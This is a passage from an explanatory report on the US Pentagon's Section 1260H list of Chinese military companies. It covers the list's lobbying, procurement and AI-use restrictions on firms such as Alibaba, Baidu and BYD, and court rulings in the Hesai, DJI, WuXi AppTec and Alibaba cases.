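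WilmerHale describes the result as a de facto blacklist of lobbyists. A large lobbying firm with many defence clients has reason to drop a listed company, whose fees are unlikely to match the defence business the firm could lose. Listed companies would then have to rely on lobbyists without defence contractors as clients, just when they most want a hearing at the Pentagon.

Alibaba sued on 23 June, and on 5 July a federal court in California ordered the Pentagon to temporarily stop applying the lobbying ban to the company. In a revised version of the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), the Pentagon informed its contracting officers of the order and told them to keep treating Alibaba as a listed company for all other purposes. The judge suspended the ban for Alibaba again in October, but neither order covers Baidu or BYD.

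### Other departments, and the rule on AI

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia mentions restrictions at two other departments in its WuXi ruling. Congress put a comparable limit on Department of Homeland Security contracts in the budget for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, so the limit lasts only if Congress renews it. Listed companies also cannot get certain kinds of support from the Department of Energy or take part in some federal research and manufacturing programmes.

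Narrower rules apply to hardware. From 18 December 2026 the Pentagon may not buy 3D printers made by listed companies, except for intelligence and electronic warfare work, and it must phase out their computers and ordinary printers by 2029, according to Kobes and colleagues. These rules matter more to a company like the server maker Inspur than to Alibaba, Baidu or BYD.

Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 restricts the use of AI, and some lawyers describe it as stricter than it is. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The section bans outright any AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or firms that High Flyer owns or backs. The Pentagon had 30 days to order such AI off its systems, and contractors may not use it in Pentagon work.

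Congress was less strict about other "covered" AI companies, a group that includes every AI developer on the Section 1260H list. It required the Secretary of Defense only to "consider" issuing guidance that excludes those companies' AI where he judges it a security risk. Contractors have to stop using the AI only if he issues that guidance.

Kobes and colleagues write that since 17 January 2026 contractors may not use any listed company's AI without a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a broader ban, on AI systems from China in general. Neither description matches the statute's wording. The law firm Freshfields is more accurate in describing the provisions as primarily targeting DeepSeek and High Flyer. The statute does not ban Alibaba's or Baidu's models without guidance from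 the Secretary, and Kobes and colleagues cite none.

The June listing may have changed nothing here, because the covered group also includes any AI company "domiciled" in China. The businesses that develop Alibaba's and Baidu's models were probably already in it.

### What could come next

The BIOSECURE Act, part of the 2026 defence act, requires the White House's Office of Management and Budget to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026. Federal agencies will eventually have to stop buying biotechnology equipment and services from those companies, and stop contracting with anyone who uses such equipment or services on federal contracts. Unlike the entity ban, this restriction covers every executive agency, including those that fund medical research.

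A Section 1260H company qualifies if it is involved "to any extent" in making, distributing, providing or procuring biotechnology equipment or services. WuXi AppTec and the genetics company BGI clearly meet that test. The wording might also cover Alibaba, since running a marketplace where laboratories buy equipment could count as distributing it, though Congress was presumably thinking of biotechnology companies.

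A company that comes off the Pentagon's list may still end up on the budget office's biotechnology list. The court in the WuXi case described a Section 1260H listing as necessary, but according to Greenberg Traurig, the budget office can also name a biotechnology company without one if a foreign adversary's government controls the company and it poses a security risk. DLA Piper's *US–China life sciences policy developments* (2026) describes the same two routes. The law firms are probably right, because Greenberg Traurig cites the specific paragraph and the court did not need to settle this question to decide WuXi's case.

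The bans will probably begin in the second half of 2028. After the budget office publishes its list, it has 180 days to issue guidance. Officials then have a year to rewrite the federal purchasing rules, and the bans begin 60 or 90 days after that. Some existing contracts get a further five years, but the two law firms disagree about which. Greenberg Traurig thinks WuXi's customers would qualify, because WuXi was not on the Pentagon's list when the act became law in December 2025. DLA Piper thinks the test is whether the company is on that list when the purchasing rules change.

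The Treasury's list of Chinese "military-industrial complex" companies matters more for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on that list. Under the 2026 defence act, the President must report to Congress on whether any Section 1260H company belongs on it. WilmerHale writes that he has two years to report, while Cleary Gottlieb writes that he must report every two years. Both accounts would fit a first report by December 2027 and more after it.

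The President must assess the companies but does not have to add any. If the Treasury added Alibaba, the effect would be far greater than that of the Pentagon's list so far. The ban would extend to funds designed to give investors exposure to its shares. Kobes and colleagues also warn that people who kept their shares might be unable to sell them later.

The Treasury has also proposed a faster security review for foreign investors who often buy stakes in American companies. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the plan would exclude any investor that is more than 10% owned by a listed company or that sells products containing a listed company's parts. A European carmaker that uses BYD batteries, for example, might be excluded.

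Congress may add more restrictions in the defence act for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CHM En Bloc 1*, a package of amendments, includes one from the Republican Elise Stefanik to strengthen the Pentagon's powers to identify and list companies. Another of her amendments before the committee would require the Pentagon to refer listed companies to the Federal Acquisition Security Council for possible exclusion from purchasing across the whole government.

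By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the bill had not yet changed anything.

### What stays legal

These rules don't restrict most ordinary business. An American can order a phone case from AliExpress, a company with no federal work can rent Alibaba's servers or advertise on Baidu, and a pension fund can buy shares in all three companies. The list is easy to confuse with others that the US government keeps, some of which do restrict private business.

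| List | Kept by | Main restriction | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | Pentagon purchases from the company | The Pentagon, its contractors and a few other agencies |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Supplying the company with American goods, software or technology without a licence | Sellers anywhere, if US export rules cover the item |
| Chinese military-industrial complex list | Treasury | Buying or selling the company's traded securities | Americans |
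| Main sanctions list | Treasury | Almost any dealing with the company, whose American assets are frozen | Americans |

The June announcement put Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on only the first of these, but it can still complicate exports to them. American rules restrict sales to "military end users" in China, a separately defined category that does not automatically include Section 1260H companies. But Kobes and colleagues describe a listing as a red flag, which means a supplier must investigate the customer before sending it anything the export rules cover. A company selling design software to Baidu may therefore have more checks to make, even if it is eventually free to sell.

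### Three cases

Leaving aside waivers and other purchasing laws, an army base that wants electric buses cannot buy them from BYD or from a BYD subsidiary that builds them in California, because the entity ban covers any company BYD controls. Until 30 June 2027, the base could apparently still buy BYD buses from an independent dealer, since its contract would be with the dealer. The product ban will then prohibit that too, because it covers finished products such as buses. It does not cover components, so the base could still buy another manufacturer's bus with a BYD battery.

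The restriction is less clear if the base hires a local firm to run a shuttle service and the firm uses BYD buses. The Pentagon would be paying for rides, and the statute does not settle whether a ride "includes" the bus.

The entity ban should not apply when a defence contractor rents computing power from Alibaba, because the Pentagon is not a party to the agreement. On Kobes and colleagues' broader reading, it might apply if the rental counted as a subcontract for Pentagon work.

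From mid-2027 the answer will depend on what the contractor does with the servers. If it sells the Pentagon a data service that runs on them, that service probably includes one of Alibaba's, so the product ban applies. The contractor could try to rely on the component exemption, but a component has to be an "item", and it is doubtful that rented computing time counts as one. If the contractor uses Alibaba only to host a website for customers in China, the ban doesn't apply. The wording is unclear about payroll and email, which support the Pentagon work but aren't part of what the Pentagon buys. For sensitive military data, the Pentagon's separate security requirements might exclude Alibaba's cloud anyway.

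The rules are hardest to apply to a contractor that downloads the weights of Alibaba's Qwen model and builds a product on them. The contractor has no contract with Alibaba and pays it nothing, so the entity ban does not apply. The product ban might apply from 2027, since it covers what a listed company "developed" as well as what it produced. But a model inside a larger program looks very much like an exempt component, if a file of numbers counts as an item. If the contractor only uses Qwen internally, to draft code or summarise documents, the Pentagon never receives the model.

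The AI rule would be much stricter if the Secretary of Defense issued guidance against Qwen. Contractors would then have to stop using the model for Pentagon work even if they never delivered it, with no exemption for components. The ban would apply even though the weights are free and Alibaba cannot see what users do with them.

It is unclear how much a contractor would have to change Qwen before it stopped being AI that Alibaba "developed". For DeepSeek and High Flyer, Congress also banned any "successor artificial intelligence". It did not repeat those words for other companies, so a heavily retrained Qwen might not be covered. The outright ban on DeepSeek's AI probably already covers some versions of Qwen, because DeepSeek has published Qwen models that it trained further on its own model's output. A contractor would need to check who had worked on the copy it downloaded.

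### What the listing has cost so far

Investors hardly reacted to the June announcement. Alibaba's shares fell by about 1% that day, Baidu's by 2.1% and BYD's by 0.7%. Baidu's had fallen much further in January 2024, after the reports about military researchers and its chatbot. Much of any loss from the listing may have come before June, because investors had known since November 2025 that the Pentagon wanted to list all three companies and had seen the names in February.

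Alibaba's later results show no obvious damage either. Its cloud revenue grew fast in the July to September quarter, the first full quarter after the listing. This is weak evidence that the listing did no harm, because Alibaba's cloud customers are mostly in China and have no reason to care about Pentagon contracts.

Alibaba told shareholders in June that it could operate as usual in the United States, which suggests that it expected little direct loss of business. Within weeks it asked a court for a preliminary injunction, which normally requires a company to show harm that winning the case later could not repair. The two positions are compatible, since a company can lose its lobbyists and some of its reputation without losing sales.

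BYD has no passenger-car business in the United States to lose. The listing could matter more if BYD accepted President Trump's invitation to build cars there, because lawmakers who want to keep Chinese vehicles out can now cite the Pentagon's finding.

Delisting from American exchanges would hurt the companies much more than the military listing does, especially Alibaba and Baidu. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called for delisting in June, but only a Treasury ban on trading would be likely to force the exchanges to do it. In January 2021 the New York Stock Exchange removed China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom after the first Trump administration barred Americans from investing in companies on an older military list.

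Baidu's planned second primary listing in Hong Kong would put its shareholders in a better position if Nasdaq ever delisted the company. But Chinese companies with American listings have had other reasons to worry about delisting for years, so the plan may not be a response to the Pentagon's list.

WuXi AppTec was far more exposed to a listing than Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. It researches, tests and manufactures drugs for other companies. It has more than 1,000 customers in the United States, many of which hold federal contracts or receive federal funds, and they provided roughly 70% of its revenue in 2025. Much is known about WuXi's losses because it had to prove them in court.

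WuXi's customers began asking about the listing within ten days. One American drug company paused all its dealings with WuXi and another put every joint project on hold. Two customers ended or moved programmes, saying they needed to keep or obtain government funding. A supplier suspended shipments. In the following weeks, a longstanding customer stopped using WuXi under a new company-wide policy, and another cancelled a collaboration that was due to start on 1 July. An online marketplace for research services made WuXi's services unavailable unless a customer arranged an exception.

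None of these companies was legally required to leave, since the BIOSECURE restrictions are still years away. They seem to have acted early because drug programmes take years, and a customer that expects to lose its supplier needs time to find another. Law firms were advising them to start looking early.

The evidence comes mainly from sworn statements by a WuXi executive and from an expert the company hired, so it is not neutral. But the Pentagon's lawyers mainly argued that most of the harm was speculative until the budget office published its own list, and that the losses were small beside WuXi's annual revenue of $6.7 billion. They have a point about size. The court said only that the documented cases were worth "millions of dollars" a year, and even $60 million would be less than 1% of revenue. The judge answered that these were the losses of the first few weeks and were still growing.

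The Pentagon's lawyers also argued that customers would return if WuXi came off the list, since several had said they were only waiting to see what would happen. The judge doubted it. A drug company that changes manufacturer may have to validate the production process again, transfer its testing methods and make new submissions to the Food and Drug Administration. Having done all that once, it is unlikely to do it again just to go back to WuXi. In August, WuXi won an injunction that stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the listing, but the injunction could not make customers return.

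## How have the courts treated these listings?

In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington issued an injunction suspending WuXi AppTec's listing, the third such suspension since 2021. Within eleven days an appeals court had also overturned all or part of each of the Pentagon's two main court victories. The judges objected to the Pentagon's evidence, reasoning or procedure, but none decided that a company was not a Chinese military company.

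| Ruling | Company | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Xiaomi (phones) | Listing suspended | Too little evidence of affiliation |
| May 2021 | Luokung (digital maps) | Listing suspended | Much the same |
| July 2025 | Hesai (sensors for cars) | Pentagon won | Enough evidence that Hesai was a military-civil fusion contributor |
| September 2025 | DJI (drones) | Pentagon won | Enough evidence of state help and of a contribution |
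| 7 August 2026 | WuXi AppTec (drug services) | Listing suspended | The Pentagon misread its sources |
| 14 August 2026 | DJI, on appeal | Partly reversed | The trial judge supplied reasons that the Pentagon had not given |
| 18 August 2026 | Hesai, on appeal | Reversed | Hesai had no chance to respond before its listing |

### What a judge can review

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary and capricious. A judge reviewing a listing under the Act considers whether officials could reasonably have concluded from the documents they had that the company is a Chinese military company, rather than deciding the matter afresh.

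The Pentagon does not need much evidence to defend a listing in court. In the WuXi case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the requirement "undemanding". The Pentagon needs only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Judges defer even more on national security and foreign affairs, and let the government decide how dangerous a tie to the Chinese state is.

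A court considers only the reasons the Pentagon gave when it listed the company, and checks them against the administrative record. Neither government lawyers nor the judge may supply a better argument later. The court also usually disregards evidence that a company first produces in court.

A listing is therefore hard to challenge when the Pentagon drew a harsh conclusion from a document it described correctly, but much easier to challenge when the document does not contain what the Pentagon reported.

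### The injunctions of 2021

Xiaomi and Luokung challenged their listings under Section 1237, the older law. They had more at stake in one respect, because Americans were then barred from investing in companies on that list. The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi relied mainly on the company's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras found that this did not show Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military, a term he took to mean something close to common ownership or control. Two months later he suspended Luokung's listing for similar reasons, and the Pentagon dropped the case against Xiaomi.

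Companies can no longer rely on that reading of "affiliated", because Congress has since defined the word much more broadly. The judge's insistence on accuracy still applies. In the WuXi ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted his remark that the Pentagon's errors about Xiaomi "do not inspire confidence".

### How Hesai and DJI first lost

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars drive themselves. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That summer the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon would drop the company because government lawyers had concluded they could not win, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October the Pentagon rescinded the listing but immediately relisted Hesai, with additional grounds and evidence.

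The trial court upheld the new version of Hesai's listing, and Hesai immediately appealed. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) explains that the case depended on the meaning of "military-civil fusion contributor" and the evidence that Hesai was one.

DJI, which dominates the market for consumer drones, lost two months later. The court upheld its listing as a contributor, but held that owning shares in a company counts as ownership under Section 1260H only with "some level of control". That could matter to other companies, since the Pentagon often bases a listing on indirect ownership by SASAC. The law firm White & Case wrote in *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* that the decision showed such challenges are difficult but potentially viable.

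### How little evidence of state help is enough

DJI's appeal shows most clearly how little the Pentagon has to prove. The Pentagon had found that DJI knowingly received help from the Chinese state. Its reason was that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". The Pentagon linked that agency to the Central Military Commission, and DJI did not dispute the link.

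The Pentagon's evidence of actual help was a news article. It reported that the agency had recognised 1,636 such centres, and that a centre "enjoys" tax benefits and cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan. DJI objected that this showed only that it was eligible for the money. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the appeals court that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had received benefits, given the article's wording and several pages describing other subsidies that DJI had sought and obtained. The court gave no weight to the assertion by DJI's lawyers that the company had never received any help through the title.

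This weakens the position of companies that the Pentagon listed because of Chinese industrial awards. Congress has also made such listings easier for the Pentagon to defend. The 2024 amendment expressly mentions companies that the Chinese government designates as a "Single Champion", so it is no longer enough for a company with that title to argue, as the toolmaker AMEC did in 2024, that the award has nothing to do with the military.

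DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said held the same recognition and made products with military uses. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had apparently never considered those companies, and that the law did not require it to investigate every similar company before listing one. A Little Giant that challenges its listing will therefore probably not succeed by pointing to the thousands of others that are not on the list.

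The argument might work better for a company whose competitor the Pentagon did consider. Innolight, for example, could ask why the Pentagon listed it in June but left out Eoptolink, even though Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had told Congress that both qualified. Innolight would still have to show that the two companies had similar ties to the Chinese state.

### Does a contributor have to contribute?

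DJI won part of its appeal because of a redacted section in the Pentagon's internal report. The section was headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", and the Pentagon had removed everything but the heading from the unclassified version. The trial judge did not read the classified text and instead found support for the claim elsewhere in the report and in the government's legal arguments.

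The appeals court held that this broke the rule against supplying an agency's reasons for it. The Pentagon's real reasons might have had nothing to do with the facts its lawyers cited in court. The appeals judges sent the case back so the trial judge could review the classified version. Under the 2024 amendment, the government can show such material to a judge without showing it to the company, so DJI could still lose because of evidence it has never seen. Garcia left it to the trial court to decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access.

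The statute is unclear about whether a company that meets one of the eight descriptions is automatically a "military-civil fusion contributor". Congress defined the whole phrase by those descriptions, which suggests that meeting one is enough. The trial court in the Hesai case rejected that reading and required the Pentagon to show separately that the company contributes to China's defence industry. In the DJI case, the Pentagon agreed with DJI that the law requires this, so the appeals court assumed it without deciding.

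Appeals judges had also pressed a government lawyer about the Pentagon's broad reading of "contributor" when they heard Hesai's case in March 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties*). They eventually decided the case on another ground.

Whether the law requires a contribution as well as an affiliation matters for much of the June list. The Pentagon called Baidu a contributor because of its affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and did not mention anything that Baidu contributes. If the law requires both, the finding is incomplete unless an internal report identifies a contribution. The law's text seems to favour treating affiliation as enough, but government lawyers would have to explain why they accepted the stricter reading in DJI's case.

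### The right to respond before a listing

Hesai won its appeal on constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away a person's or company's liberty or property without due process of law. Damage to a company's reputation counts as such a loss only if the company also loses a legal right or suffers a stigma so severe that it is largely shut out of its business.

The first of these routes goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The Court held that she was entitled to a hearing first, because the notices both shamed her and took away a right that other residents had. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) found that a Section 1260H listing has the same two effects, since it publicly labels the company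 and automatically disqualifies it from certain government contracts and financial support. Hesai did not have to name a particular contract it wanted.

Before finalising a listing, the Pentagon must tell the company which unclassified materials it intends to rely on and give it a meaningful opportunity to respond. The court took this requirement from its earlier rulings on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, which accepted that a written response could be enough. The Pentagon does not have to disclose classified evidence.

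Government lawyers argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties, for instance by moving assets into new firms. This worry is sensible in some cases, and the court left room for an exception if the Pentagon can show a specific need for secrecy. But the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company, would hide its ties. Hesai had also been on the list already, so it knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

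The Pentagon also argued, and the trial court had agreed, that the missing step made no difference because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. Garcia replied that nobody could know what difference a response would have made. The Pentagon had added new grounds when it relisted Hesai, and the company had been unable to address them.

Four days earlier, a different panel of judges had rejected the same kind of constitutional claim from DJI. The outcomes differed because the two companies argued differently. DJI argued only that the stigma had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to maintain when one estimate in the ruling gave it 90% of the global consumer drone market. It had mentioned its exclusion from Pentagon contracts but did not build an argument on it, so the court treated that argument as forfeited.

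Hesai won its case but stayed on the list. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the October 2024 listing. By then, the Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June 2026, and Garcia noted that the failure to give notice "may already have recurred" in that update. Other companies on the June list can now make the same complaint in Washington's federal courts, though the ruling does not bind the California court hearing Alibaba's case. If they win, they may get only a chance to answer the evidence while staying on the list.

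### WuXi AppTec and the stake that never existed

WuXi's case was about whether the Pentagon had read its own sources correctly. The company sued on 11 June 2026, three days after the listing, challenging the evidence and raising constitutional claims. Chief Judge James Boasberg found the challenge to the evidence strong enough to decide the motion and did not rule on the rest.

BioCentury's *DoD presents case for designating WuXi AppTec a Chinese military company* (2026) summarizes the evidence the Pentagon presented to the court in July for its three findings about WuXi AppTec: a 5.32% holding by a state-controlled fund, five studies with major universities and an obesity study at a PLA hospital. WuXi replied that officials had started with the conclusion they wanted and then done "a handful of internet searches", according to BioCentury's *WuXi AppTec says 1260H listing based on ‘demonstrably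 false’ assertions* (2026).

The 5.32% came from a 2019 web post that listed WuXi among the top holdings of the AVIC Military-Civilian Integration Selected Fund, an investment fund of the state aircraft maker AVIC. The figure meant that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio, but the Pentagon took it to mean that the fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the resulting claim "flat-out wrong".

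WuXi worked out how large the difference was from AVIC's public reports:

- In 2019, 5.32% of WuXi would have been worth about $850 million, which puts the value of the whole company at roughly $16 billion (850 million ÷ 0.0532).
- That is more than 40 times the fund's total assets at the end of 2019, so the fund had less than about $21 million and could not have bought such a stake.
- The shares that the fund actually held were worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of WuXi.

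If these figures are right, the Pentagon overstated the holding by a factor of more than 4,000. The judge did not adopt them because they are the company's own calculations and were not in the administrative record. Ropes & Gray goes too far in presenting the $200,000 figure as the court's conclusion.

The figures also don't quite match. If $200,000 was 5.32% of the fund, the fund was worth only about $3.8 million, not $21 million. The most likely explanation is timing, because the 5.32% dates from the second quarter of 2019 and the fund's total assets from the end of the year. The mismatch doesn't affect the result, because a fund of either size was far too small to own 5.32% of WuXi.

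The Pentagon had also cited a 2024 article as evidence of a further, "undisclosed" AVIC investment. But the article described the same 2019 holding and stated that it was 5.32% of the fund's net assets. The Pentagon should therefore have corrected its reading of the first source.

Government lawyers argued that an agency may choose between plausible interpretations of the evidence. Boasberg agreed but wrote that the Pentagon had misstated the evidence rather than interpreted it. He did not decide whether the tiny actual stake could count as indirect ownership, because the Pentagon had never considered that question. The stake almost certainly could not count under the trial court's reading in DJI's case, which requires some control.

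WuXi would probably have caught this mistake if it had seen the report before the listing. Talking to officials without seeing their evidence had worked for it once. In its complaint, WuXi AppTec (2026) credited a meeting in August 2024 with keeping it off the January 2025 list. The law may also have helped keep it off, since Congress had added affiliation as a ground for listing only two weeks before that list came out.

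### Laboratory work reported as partnership

The Pentagon based its finding about SASTIND, the defence-industry agency, on five sets of drug studies. It wrote that WuXi had conducted them "in partnership with" five universities that SASTIND supervises: Peking, Xiamen, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Jilin and Sichuan. It added that a WuXi subsidiary had received approval for the studies from China's Ministry of Science and Technology.

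All of this came from one table, the ministry's list of approvals from October 2022 for using human genetic material in drug studies. The table has separate entries for the applicant, the medical institution, the research organisation running the study under contract, and any third-party laboratory. The approvals went to the applicants, which were mostly global drug companies. The medical institutions were hospitals affiliated with the universities. WuXi and its subsidiaries appeared only as third-party laboratories, and the table recorded no agreement between them and the universities.

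WuXi's co-chief executive said that the applicant chooses the hospital and the laboratory and signs a separate contract with each. WuXi would then test samples at its own site without dealing with the hospital or university. The account is plausible, but it came from the company and was outside the record, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used it only to illustrate what the Pentagon might have missed.

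Boasberg accepted that laboratory work might amount to affiliation, depending on the relationship, but the Pentagon had to describe the work accurately and explain why the association was "close". He used a comparison with the University of Michigan, an applicant in the same table, to show why this was necessary.

The PLA finding depended on one line of the same table, which listed a study at the PLA General Hospital. The applicant was Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and WuXi's Shanghai subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories. The Pentagon noted that nothing showed the study had ended. The judge answered that WuXi's laboratory work, even if it was continuing, did not mean that WuXi had run a study with the hospital.

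The Pentagon lost the court's deference because it reported something that the table did not show, not because of a disagreement about how much risk WuXi poses. It could have argued that testing samples from a PLA hospital is itself too close a tie, and a judge might well have deferred to that view.

### Is there such a thing as "indirect affiliation"?

Boasberg also doubted whether the Pentagon's phrase "indirectly affiliated" matches the statute. He thought the statute's words "directly or indirectly" most naturally apply only to ownership and control. If they applied to everything that follows them, the law would also cover a company "indirectly" acting as an agent in an unofficial capacity, which is awkward English and an odd idea.

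His other reason was that Congress had already defined affiliation to include informal association, so it is unclear what "indirect" would add. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left the question open, because the Pentagon's evidence failed whichever way the statute is read.

The grammatical point is good but may not help companies much, because the Pentagon could drop the word "indirectly" and call a tie through a third party a close informal association. But it could no longer rely on a chain of intermediaries without explaining how close the two ends are.

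Tencent has the most to gain from a ruling on this, because the only ground the Pentagon published for it in June was an indirect affiliation with the PLA. Baidu would gain less, because the Pentagon also found that it is a contributor and did not use the word "indirect" in that finding.

### Why the judge did not wait for a final decision

To get an injunction, a company that is likely to win its case must also show that it will suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. Irreparable harm looked like the most uncertain part of WuXi's motion. At the hearing on 22 July, the judge was sceptical of important parts of the government's case but gave no hint about the harm, according to BioCentury's *WuXi AppTec’s injunction may hinge on ‘irreparable harm’* (2026).

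Lost sales do not normally count as irreparable harm, because the losing party in a lawsuit can pay damages later. But the US government is immune from most claims for such damages, so a company generally cannot recover them. The loss must still be substantial to count as irreparable. The judge found that WuXi met this standard because it could document customers who had left and were unlikely to return. He also counted the damage to its reputation, noting that a member of Congress had described the list in 2023 as a way to "name and shame" companies.

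Other companies may find this harder to prove. If Baidu or BYD asked for an injunction, the Pentagon's lawyers would cite the company's reassurances to investors as evidence against it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also had to weigh the public interest. The Pentagon argued that Congress and the President both wanted Chinese influence out of military supply chains. The judge agreed that this was important, but noted that Congress had also required a published justification for each listing and that the public has an interest in an accurate list. It mattered that the Pentagon had cited no classified intelligence about WuXi. A judge would probably be more reluctant to suspend a listing like DJI's, where part of the reasoning is secret.

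The government devoted only one sentence to asking the court to pause the injunction during any appeal, and Judge Boasberg refused. It also wanted WuXi to post a substantial bond, in case the order forced the Pentagon to buy services it did not want. Boasberg set the bond at one dollar because the order did not require anyone to buy anything from WuXi.

### What happened after the WuXi ruling

The injunction lasts only while the lawsuit continues, and it left every other company's listing in place. The judge expressly left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the statute. He did not find that WuXi is harmless or that it falls outside the legal definition of a Chinese military company.

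In August, the Pentagon declined to say whether it would appeal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). The government normally has 60 days to appeal an injunction. That period would have ended in early October, and there has been no public report of an appeal.

In November, three months after the ruling, the Pentagon removed WuXi from the list. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dates the notice to 9 November (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*), while Bureaucracy Times gives the 10th. The government probably posted the notice for public inspection a day before formally publishing it, as it had done with the June list. WuXi's Hong Kong shares rose by about 6% on the 10th.

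The Pentagon stated in the notice that it was removing WuXi to comply with the court order. It did not admit that the listing was wrong, and it reserved the right to relist the company on "additional or supplementary grounds". Chinese commentators quoted by Zhang nevertheless called the removal a significant victory for all Chinese companies facing American restrictions. It does encourage other companies to sue, but a company whose ties the Pentagon has described correctly cannot expect the same result.

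The timing helps WuXi because the White House budget office's first list of biotechnology companies of concern is due by 18 December 2026. Unless the Pentagon relists WuXi before then, the budget office could include it only through the route that does not require a Section 1260H listing, as Ropes & Gray explains.

The Pentagon had not announced a new listing of WuXi by early December. If it tries to list WuXi again, the Hesai ruling should require it to show the company the unclassified evidence first, unless it can justify keeping the plan secret.

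## What has Alibaba's lawsuit decided, and have others sued?

Alibaba has won a ruling about its lobbyists, but no court has decided whether the company belongs on the list. On 26 October 2026, a federal judge in San Jose, California, ordered the Pentagon to stop enforcing the lobbying ban in connection with Alibaba while its lawsuit continues. Alibaba is still legally designated a Chinese military company and subject to the entity ban. Two BYD subsidiaries sued over the lobbying ban in September. Baidu apparently has not sued.

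### The lawsuit

Alibaba and its American subsidiary, Alibaba Group (U.S.) Inc., sued on 23 June, 15 days after the listing. The defendants are the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg, and Michael Cadenazzi, whose office manages the list. Judge Eumi K. Lee is hearing the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Alibaba makes five claims:

- The listing is arbitrary and capricious, exceeds the Pentagon's legal powers and lacks sufficient evidence.
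- The Pentagon did not follow the procedure that the law requires.
- The listing violates Alibaba's constitutional rights, which is a separate ground for setting aside an agency's decision.
- The government violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government. This is the main argument against the lobbying ban.
- The government violated the Fifth Amendment, because the listing is too vague and Alibaba had no due process.

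Alibaba wants the court to take it off the list, block the lobbying ban and make the government pay its legal fees.

The complaint also describes Alibaba as an ordinary commercial company. CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* reports that Alibaba told the court that large American institutions such as JPMorgan, Citigroup and BlackRock dominate its shareholder base. The Pentagon did not find that the Chinese state owned Alibaba, so this argument does little to rebut the listing, because a company with American shareholders can still work closely with a Chinese ministry.

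### The July truce

Alibaba asked Lee to block the lobbying ban on 30 June, the day it took effect. It did not ask her to suspend the listing while the case proceeded, although WuXi AppTec had made that request in its own case in Washington. This was probably because Alibaba had less evidence of harm. WuXi could name customers who had left, whereas Alibaba had told its shareholders that it could operate as usual. Cabili reports that Alibaba said the label had already lost it business partners, but the loss of its lobbyists was much easier to document.

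Alibaba told the court that its more than two dozen registered lobbyists had all withdrawn their registrations within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). It argued that no established lobbying firm would represent it if that meant giving up the tens of thousands of companies that contract with the Pentagon.

An unnamed source told Reuters that Alibaba had fired dozens of lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). If so, Alibaba would find it harder to blame the government for losing them. Alibaba's version, that the firms left, is more plausible because they had an obvious reason to leave and the Pentagon could have checked the claim against public lobbying registrations.

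Lee did not rule on any of this in July. In a video conference on 2 July, she told the two sides to try to agree on temporary measures. They reached an agreement the next day, and she approved it on 5 July. The Pentagon maintained that the ban "fully complies with the US Constitution" but accepted a pause to give the court time to assess the ban.

An Alibaba spokesperson welcomed the order and said the company would now have "proper channels to communicate our views" (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba wins reprieve on US lobbying after Pentagon blacklisted companies*). But the order was a truce between the parties, so it is not evidence of what the judge thought of Alibaba's argument.

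The pause was due to end when Lee ruled on Alibaba's request or 60 days after the hearing, whichever came first. The hearing was on 27 August, and Lee ruled on 26 October, the sixtieth day.

### The October injunction

Lee's order bars the government from denying a company a Pentagon contract because the company, its parent or a subsidiary does business with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. The order therefore also benefits contractors and lobbying firms, but only where work for Alibaba would otherwise be the reason for denying the contract.

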